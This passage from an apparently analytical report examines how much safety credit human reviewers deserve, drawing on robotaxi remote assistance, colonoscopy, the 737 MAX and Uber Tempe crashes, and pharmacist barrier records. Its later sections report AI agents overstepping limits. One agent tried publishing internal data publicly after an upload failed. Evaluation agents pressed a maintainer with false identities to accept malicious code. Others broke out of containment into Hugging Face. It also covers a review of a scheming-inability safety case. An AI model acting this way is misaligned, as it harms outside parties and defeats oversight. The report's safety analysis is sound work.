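| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | 12-hour shifts, day or night | Coursework, shadowing and skill assessments |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Shifts of 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | Simulation tests, then supervised work with live vehicles |
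| Tesla | Advise, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work | Simulated cases, approval by a team lead, random audits |
| Waymo | Advise; a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph has seen use only in training | Typically nine-hour shifts | A test for each type of request, retraining every six months |

Waymo says its remote staff usually answer within "a matter of seconds". Most of that is thinking time, since the median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe when staff only give advice. Tesla, whose staff may take direct control, gave no figures for delay.

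All seven companies say that the vehicle can operate safely without its remote staff. Aurora (2026) has a safety requirement that a truck remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. If this is true, a slow answer causes a delay rather than a crash, so the remote specialist is not a safety barrier and the company doesn't need credit for one.

One incident shows why the claim needs testing. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and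 the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The findings are preliminary, and the agency has not determined a cause.

The car had protected the children by stopping, and the agent's wrong answer removed that protection, so a safety analysis should count the answer as an initiating event. Companies reply that their software rejects unsafe advice, and it surely can reject some, such as a suggested path that a cyclist is riding into. But the car requested help because it couldn't reliably detect whether the bus's signals were active, so it couldn't reliably reject a wrong answer about them either. For questions like this, the company relies on the agent for safety, whatever it calls the job, and it needs to know how often agents answer wrongly.

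The public doesn't know this, or even how often vehicles ask for help. Markey's office reports that every company declined to disclose how often its staff step in. Waymo says its cars resolve a large majority of their requests before an agent replies, and that it measures agents on correctness and speed, so it presumably has the relevant numbers. Motional, another of the seven, reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 to 6 per cent of its remote interactions after 2022. Without the total number of interactions, this shows that the mix of requests changed, but not whether vehicles needed less help.

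Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo has evidence on this question. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but they measure harm directly, unlike an approval rate. They support a claim about the whole system as Waymo ran it, but they can't show how much of the safety came from the remote assistants, or whether the system would stay as safe if each assistant had to serve three times as many cars.

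### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the video, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only the examinations without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

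Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so if the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients they would once have identified. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

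The result fits the argument that supervision erodes skill, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, a decline even with its help suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

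The detection rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because nobody knows how many patients in each period had an adenoma. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for a year and then test all the doctors on the same recorded examinations with known findings. For now, a hospital has no basis for quantifying how much skill its pharmacists lose.

### Turning a log into evidence

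The missing error count has to come from people who don't know what the reviewer decided. In the invented log of 1,000 outputs, independent experts could check all 20 rejections and a random 300 of the 980 approvals. For reviewer B, they would find ten correct rejections and, on average, about three errors among the 300 approvals. That implies about ten missed errors across all 980 approvals and a catch rate of 50 per cent. The estimate is rough, since three errors in the sample are compatible with a catch rate from about 30 to nearly 80 per cent, but it would still rule out reviewers A and C.

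This method fails when errors are rare. The hospital's pharmacists approve about 19,700 orders a year, and if their catch rate is 60 per cent, only 1.6 of those orders are harmful. A random check of 1,000 approved orders would almost certainly find none. By the usual calculation, finding none in a sample of that size is still consistent with up to about 59 harmful orders among the approvals. The hospital could sample more heavily from risky drugs, but when errors are this rare, only planted-error tests will give it a useful estimate of the catch rate.

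For each case, the software should also log when the pharmacist opened the order, whether she opened the patient's record, how long the queue was, and how long she had been on shift. An average over the whole session would have hidden Anthropic's fall from 17 to 5 per cent. If the hospital finds that reviews shrink from 60 seconds to 15 at the busiest hour, it should measure the catch rate at that hour separately, and claim no credit for reviews in that hour until it has done so.

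Finally, someone has to follow each rejection to its outcome. The hospital should follow each rejected order until the patient has the right drug, and record how long that took, because a prescriber may send the same wrong order again and a second pharmacist may approve it. Software agents can respond to an obstacle by trying something worse. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before the automated check blocked it. A log that ended with "upload failed" would have left out the attempt to publish, which was the dangerous part.

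Collecting these records means watching employees closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the hospital rewards long reviews, pharmacists can leave orders open while they do something else, and if it rewards rejections, they can reject more good orders.

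## Investigations of accidents and near misses

A log records what a reviewer decided, but seldom the circumstances. After a serious accident, investigators can reconstruct the circumstances from recorders, cameras and interviews, and compare what people did with what the safety analysis assumed they would do. One of the clearest comparisons concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

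### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted on a sensor's readings of the angle of the oncoming air. If those readings were too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

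Boeing's hazard analysis included unwanted MCAS activation. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column and follow a memorised procedure to deal with the fault.

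The word "immediate" came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and the NTSB gives no figure in seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its own investigation in September 2020. It reported that federal guidelines presumed a response within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

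Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the equipment, procedures and training had to provide. Counting on the pilots therefore weakened the case for other barriers. A hospital does something similar if it expects its pharmacist to catch tenfold overdoses and so accepts software without a hard dose limit.

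Boeing checked its assumptions in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because Boeing wanted to test the response to the stabilizer movement whatever its cause. On a real aircraft, a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

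The pilots' response was therefore not independent of the initiating event, because the same faulty sensor caused both the dangerous movement and the confusion in which they had to recognise it. A hospital would repeat Boeing's mistake if it tested the pharmacist with one wrong dose in a quiet queue, when a real fault might corrupt the recorded weights of every patient on a ward and set off thirty alerts at once. At least some tests should start with the underlying fault and include all its effects.

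### Three crews with the same fault

Three crews faced this fault, two on the flights that crashed and one on the first aircraft's previous flight. All three had the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts.

| Flight | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several MCAS movements, noticed the automatic trimming and switched off the electric trim | Trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed |
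| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently switched off the electric trim, which was on again shortly before impact | All 157 people died |

These pilots all trimmed against the movement, as Boeing expected, but none of them started the procedure for a runaway stabilizer at the first movement. One possible reason is that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped when they trimmed and started again about five seconds later.

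The Ethiopian crew discussed the right switches and seem to have used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. A correct action can come too late to be sufficient, so an analyst should measure the time available up to the point where the planned action stops working, which may be well before the crash.

The second crash happened even though the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual four months earlier. The addition described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. A correct written procedure is necessary, but this case is strong evidence against treating it as proof that people will carry it out correctly.

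When the NTSB released its recommendations, its chairman stressed that they addressed the gap between the assumptions and the crews' real experience, and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Separating the two was sensible because Boeing had to design for the pilots that airlines employ, even if better pilots could have saved both aircraft. The first crew's success shows that recovery was feasible, but a safety analysis must establish how reliably ordinary crews would manage it.

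### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany an unwanted control movement, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted the same for other American airliners and asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods, design standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first, and a requirement to install them.

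A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but was concerned that manufacturers still did not have to use them.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to write rules requiring any manufacturer that significantly changes an existing airliner to assess how individual failures affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. In August 2024 the FAA published a revised rule on safety assessments for airliners and replaced the guidance it had used since 1988.

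The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems met current standards. Congress then exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing make specific safety improvements, including a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Lawmakers therefore accepted a partial remedy for these aircraft, even after two crashes that involved confusing alerts.

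Requiring "realistic" response times is progress, but someone still has to determine them. An AI deployer could adopt the requirement without waiting for a regulator, by writing down the response time it assumes and the test that supports that assumption. It should also give both to whoever approves the system, because an approver who sees only the final hazard rating can't know how much that rating depends on a person.

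Boeing redesigned MCAS, in addition to improving pilot training, to return the MAX to service. The new version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree, so pilots have to rescue the aircraft from a single bad sensor less often. Reducing the need for rescues is usually a better use of effort than trying to make them faster.

### The test driver in Tempe

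In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet.

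NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
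| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

When the system recognised the emergency, it was too late for the operator to stop the car. Uber had also designed the system to delay hard braking for one second, both to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take control. After that second, if hard braking could make the crash less severe but not prevent it, the system would instead sound a warning and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The operator was therefore the only effective barrier for a pedestrian whom the system could not classify, and she had to notice the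 danger before any warning sounded.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the nuclear regulator's terms, the intervention was feasible. But from the end of the curve, the operator had only 1.9 seconds to see the pedestrian, decide and brake fully. With the factor-of-two margin that the chemical consultants require for plant operators, she would have had less than one second. That margin may be too strict for driving, where people often react quickly, but even without it, a two-second glance at the tablet, which was part of her job, would have used up all her time.

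Her phone was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash.

Nothing in the operator's training or good work record measured whether she watched the road on an ordinary night after months of uneventful driving. Uber's training took at least three weeks and included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, a written exam, a driving test and supervised trips with a mentor. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode and had no disciplinary record. Late in 2017 Uber gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

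Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting events. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber described the change as an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles.

The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the first and took away a layer of protection. The second operator would not have watched the road all the time, because the laptop also needed attention, but having a colleague in the next seat would probably have deterred the first from watching television. The change therefore removed some supervision as well as some help. Uber could easily have overlooked this if it had considered only whether one person could manage the note-taking.

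Uber could have supervised operators through the camera in each car, but it rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. They kept no record of checks that found nothing, so Uber could not estimate how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

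The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which agrees with the experiments on people who rarely find an error. If distraction is typical, a company has to expect it and cannot count on a rule against phones to prevent it.

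When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left the factory braking system on. It also limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Comparable measures for a software agent would be checking in real time that someone is watching it and limiting the damage it can do before they respond.

The NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to require a safety report from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company adequately monitors its operators. It asked Arizona to require an application that explains how the company will manage inattention, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published a voluntary best practice on choosing, training and supervising test drivers in November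 2019, and the engineering body SAE International revised its voluntary guidance on road testing, J3018, in December 2020. Both are useful models for deployers, but a company that follows them still has to measure whether its drivers pay attention.

### Why accident reports cannot supply a failure probability

Two of the three 737 crews failed to recover. If the true failure probability were 0.1, a random sample of three flights would include at least two failures only about 3 per cent of the time, but these flights were not chosen at random. Investigators examined two of them because they crashed, and the third because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

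After landing, the pilot who had recovered control told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account of his report does not mention the automatic trimming that he had switched off. People who prevent an accident often leave only a partial record of what happened, and without a crash, others have little reason to ask for more.

The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose investigators examine every failure but only a fraction *s* of the successes, and the true failure probability is *p*. Then:

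share of investigated cases that are failures = p / (p + s × (1 − p))

If investigators examine every failure but only one success in a hundred, a pharmacist who misses 10 per cent of wrong orders will seem to fail in 92 per cent of the investigated cases, and one who misses 40 per cent will seem to fail in nearly 99 per cent. Anyone who read only the investigations would think both pharmacists useless and could hardly tell them apart, although only the first qualifies for credit.

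The Tempe investigation has the same limitation. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Some operators presumably braked for them, but nobody investigates crossings that end safely.

A single investigation can disprove a claim about how people will always behave. Boeing's analysis relied on the pilots responding immediately and correctly, so one crew that responded differently was enough to show that the analysis had left something out. But one failure would not disprove a claim that people fail one time in ten, because that claim predicts some failures. Investigations are therefore most useful to deployers as a source of conditions to include in their own tests, such as several simultaneous alerts or a long uneventful shift.

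### A maintainer whom nobody had counted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, produced a rare investigation of a successful intervention. In July 2026, it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters deliberately switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

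In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer had some of the qualities of a good barrier. The maintainer worked outside AISI, had the authority to refuse the code, and could inspect it directly instead of relying on the agent's account. The code could not enter the project without approval, so there was no need to decide quickly. The maintainer was better placed than the pharmacist who reads only the AI's summary.

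But AISI had not trained the maintainer, assigned them the task or warned them that an AI agent might attempt such a thing. Code review may have been a planned barrier for the software project, but it was not one for AISI's experiment. The maintainer prevented harm, like the nurse who happens to notice an odd-looking pill, but AISI had no basis for counting this intervention as a safeguard in advance.

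The success is also very weak evidence about how the next attempt would go. By the formula for clean test records, one success in one trial rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent. Another maintainer might have been tired or trusted the false identities. It would also be unfair for an AI laboratory to include strangers in its safety argument when they have not agreed to the job and receive no support for it.

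When an outsider catches an error, the organisation should count the case as a failure of every planned barrier that the error passed. If a nurse stops a wrong dose that the pharmacist approved, the hospital may classify the incident as "no harm", but it should also record the case as a miss by the pharmacist. Hospitals that collect such reports would learn about failures that never become accidents.

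The initiating event, an unsanctioned action, occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough rates, and they can't be applied to ordinary use because the filters were off and a faulty task description sometimes led agents to believe they had to exceed the task's limits. The runs also weren't independent, since some later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind.

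AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security staff noticing unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. A stop drill timed from the alert would have recorded a one-hour response, even though the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. AISI had relied on general security monitoring and is now adding monitoring that can block an action during an evaluation. It is also restricting the agents' internet access to rely less on someone noticing misbehaviour.

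### OpenAI found out after the harm

The delay was longer at OpenAI that same month, when its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates on OpenAI's side come from its technical report, and those on Hugging Face's side from that company's own technical report, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

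| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline, makes changes and resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | First recorded action against Hugging Face |
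| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face's security team cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Counting from 8 July, OpenAI had about three days to prevent the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems. It received the alert that led to the discovery after 11 days, on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI stopped the evaluations by the day after it began investigating, but even an instant response to the alert would have come six days after the last recorded action.

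Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported detecting and responding to an autonomous AI system, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's security team limited the harm but did not prevent it, since about four and a half days passed between the first and last recorded actions. As in the AISI case, the people who stopped the agents did not work for the organization running them.

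OpenAI's notice also came too late to protect the stolen credentials. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Notice to an affected organisation can be a barrier if it arrives while the organisation can still block access or warn its users. A deployer that wants to count notice as a barrier has to measure the time from the agent's first harmful action to when the affected organisation can act on the warning. Measuring from the deployer's own discovery to its first email will usually make the delay look much shorter.

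OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene after the alert of 27 June, which came 14 days before the compromise began. Detection worked, staff investigated the alert, and there was plenty of time to act, but OpenAI decided to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

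That decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the on-call staff did not know what would happen in July. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI intervened on 5 July by taking the affected service offline, but it resumed evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day through a different weakness. The company had fixed the fault it found but had not established that the agents would stay contained.

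The captain of the Lion Air flight that landed safely switched the electric trim back on after stopping it, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. He could do this because he was watching for the fault and had his hand near the switch. An organisation that restarts an AI agent after stopping it should likewise assign someone to watch for the same behaviour and authorise them to stop the agent again without asking.

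## What the file for a human barrier should contain

After the crash in Tempe, investigators could compare what Uber's test driver did with what her job required, because Uber had defined the job. To find a gap between the two before an accident, an organisation needs a written description of what it expects the person to do and evidence that the person can do it. Two 2026 reviews suggest that safety cases for AI systems often lack one or both.

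### What reviewers found missing

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need some understanding of its own situation and as much stealth as the most skilled humans to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither. The stealth requirement depends on human oversight. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

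This argument avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good, but DeepMind acknowledged weaknesses in this argument. It said that a model might act too fast for people to respond, get more chances to do harm than an employee, or write code that reviewers can't follow. It also said that oversight might be weaker for AI than for employees, especially if people had to review large volumes of AI-written code, and that commercial pressure might weaken it further.

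*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method for dividing a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then finding doubts that could overturn each claim. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, traced routes to harm and wrote "counter-cases", which argue that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

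One counter-case concerned human oversight. DeepMind had not defined who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene, or how to escalate a problem or shut the model down. It also had not shown how well the reviewers perform. In its own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection, which gave some reason for concern.

The review also gave examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that a single bad change can pass ordinary controls and cause severe damage. Both were accidents, so they don't establish that ordinary oversight would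 miss a deliberate saboteur.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, although the model's published documentation cites the case. A research paper can reasonably omit who is on duty. One of the review's authors also helped develop Assurance 2.0, and some of the criticisms concern departures from its format. But the objection about oversight applies under any format, because an outsider can't estimate how often human review fails without knowing who does it and how.

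*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in 112 studies of AI safety cases and related safety arguments, available up to August 2025. Many studies cited adversarial tests or audits without specifying how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence was, or which claim it supported. Some argued that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

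Nearly all of these were journal articles, preprints or conference papers, so companies' internal files may be better or worse. Even so, the gaps are easy to reproduce. One of Lee and colleagues' own sample arguments is that human review and escalation provide a second barrier if automated filters fail. A hospital that copied this sentence into its safety case would be stating an intention without giving an auditor anything to check.

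### A record for one barrier

Each human barrier that a safety analysis credits should have a short record. Much of the format for this record already exists in industry. Equinor's *Barrier Management and SCE Traceability*, software documentation from the Norwegian energy company, describes a barrier record with a status, failure probability, owner, related hazards and evidence. A separate performance standard can specify the response time, test interval and acceptance criteria. Each evidence entry lists the document, revision and relevant passage, so an auditor can trace a number to its source.

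That format suits equipment but needs additions for a person who reviews AI output. The last column of the table shows which items are existing practice and which are inferred. The inferred items follow from the experiments, logs and accidents described earlier, but no industry has tested the complete record.

| Entry | What it should state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and sign | The specific harm, and the first sign a person could notice | Practice in chemical plants |
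| Action | What the person does, until the harm can no longer happen | Practice in chemical plants |
| Time | Time available and time required, with a source for each | Practice: Bridges and colleagues |
| Information | What the person sees, and which system supplies it | Practice in nuclear plants; checking whether the AI supplies it is inference |
| Authority | What the person may refuse, and who can overrule the refusal | EU law requires authority; naming who can overrule is inference |
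| Procedure | The current written guide | Practice in chemical and nuclear plants |
| People | The roles on duty and everyone who may stand in | Practice in chemical and nuclear plants |
| Training | Content, dates and who attended | Practice in chemical and nuclear plants |
| Workload limit | The most outputs one person may review in an hour | Inference |
| Test results | Errors presented and missed, by type and person, with dates | Practice for alarm drills and airport screening; inference for AI review |
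| Failure probability | The number claimed, and the software version and conditions it applies to | Practice for the number; inference for the conditions |
| Owner | Who keeps the barrier working | Practice: Equinor |
| Auditor | Who checks the record, and when | Practice: Bridges and colleagues |

The owner should be someone who can change the staffing or pause the system, but naming an owner must not make that person take the blame for a faulty product. DeepMind's reviewers recommend that a safety case name the organisation as its author, rather than individual employees, because the organisation is responsible for the release and people find criticism uncomfortable. In a hospital, the chief pharmacist can maintain the record while the hospital takes responsibility for the claim.

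The auditor needs to be more skeptical than the owner. The DeepMind team began by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter its creators' confirmation bias. An auditor of the pharmacist's record could do the same by planting a few errors the pharmacy has never seen and asking for the worst error it recently missed.

### Promises and proof

Auditors' distinction between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness is useful for reading such a record. A control's design is effective if the control would work when people carried it out as described. Its operation is effective if people do carry it out that way and it works. PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, from the board that regulates auditors of American public companies, requires an audit report on a company's financial controls to state that the audit tested and evaluated both. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor's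 opinion covers whether the controls are effective as of a specific date, the company's year-end.

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, applies this distinction to human review of AI. It separates the control an organisation states, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism operated. For example, a policy may require approval while the workflow makes approval effectively automatic. The article also warns that a heavily documented process can still be ineffective.

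Chemical industry documents can also mix planned measures with completed ones. In the hazard table that Bridges and colleagues reproduce, the operator's switch to another storage tank is already labeled a human protection layer, but the written guide and yearly practice that would qualify it are still only recommended. Until the plant has done both, a reader who copies only the label into a risk calculation will claim credit for the layer too early.

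The next table shows a completed record for the hospital's pharmacists, with invented figures. The second column lists promises about the design, and the third lists evidence of operation.

| Entry | What the hospital states | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and sign | A harmful order passes the dose check and reaches a patient; the first sign is a conflict with the patient's record | A list of the system's known mistakes from a trial |
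| Action | Reject the order, call the prescriber, trace the wrong value | Dispensing logs confirm that rejected orders stayed blocked |
| Time | 5 minutes available per order, 2.5 required | 95 in 100 full checks took 2.5 minutes or less |
| Information | Allergies, weight and kidney results come directly from the hospital's records, without the AI's summary | Pharmacists opened the record for 97 in 100 orders |
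| Authority | A pharmacist can refuse any order alone, and a manager cannot release it | 300 refusals last year, none reversed by a manager |
| Procedure | Refusal guide, version 3 | A spot check in May found it one click from the order |
| People | Four regular pharmacists; no credit for agency staff | Login records show no agency shifts this year |
| Training | One day on this system, with a yearly refresher | All four attended in January |
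| Workload limit | 12 orders an hour for each pharmacist | 2 in 100 orders arrived above the limit |
| Test results | 29 planted errors a year for each pharmacist; at most 6 misses in 116 | September 2025 to August 2026: 5 misses in 116 |
| Failure probability | 0.1, for software version 4.2 and the current screen | The tests support a rate below about 9 per cent |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist, who can pause the system | She paused it for a day in March |
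| Auditor | A pharmacist from another hospital, yearly | Last audit in June, including ten new planted errors |

In the third column, attendance records and refusal counts are weak evidence of performance, and only the planted-error tests measure the failure probability. The other entries help an auditor judge whether a good result will last. If the pharmacists had passed the tests but skipped the patient's record in half their ordinary reviews, the auditor should doubt that the tests represent normal work.

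The test entry should also break down the results by type of error. Suppose 29 of the 116 planted errors were omissions, such as a missing allergy, and the pharmacists missed three of those and two of the other 87. The overall result supports a failure probability of 0.1 as long as about a quarter of the harmful orders that reach the pharmacists are omissions. It doesn't support 0.1 for omissions alone, because three misses in 29 are consistent with a miss rate as high as 25 per cent.

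### Rules for losing the credit

A record describes a system and its staff at a particular time, and both change. DeepMind stated that its safety case would also hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The outside reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable, and that developers would meanwhile be working to add some of the abilities the safety case depended on the model lacking. They recommended defining in advance what would require a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment.

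The rules for withdrawing credit from a human barrier should take effect automatically, because someone who has to decide whether to withdraw it will be under pressure to keep the system running, and a missed deadline rarely looks dangerous by itself. Restoring the credit should require a deliberate decision and the auditor's agreement. The following rules are inferences, except for the general principle that changes and failed tests should prompt a review.

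| Event | Credit that lapses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | All | A planted-error test with the new version's mistakes |
| New interface | All, unless the auditor accepts a written reason why it cannot affect detection | A test on the new screen |
| More than 12 orders an hour | For orders above the limit | A return to the limit, or tests at the higher volume |
| New or agency pharmacist | For that person's reviews | Training and an adequate test record |
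| Overdue test | All, from the due date | The missing test |
| Seven or more misses in the latest 116 tests | All | A remedy for the cause, then a new test |

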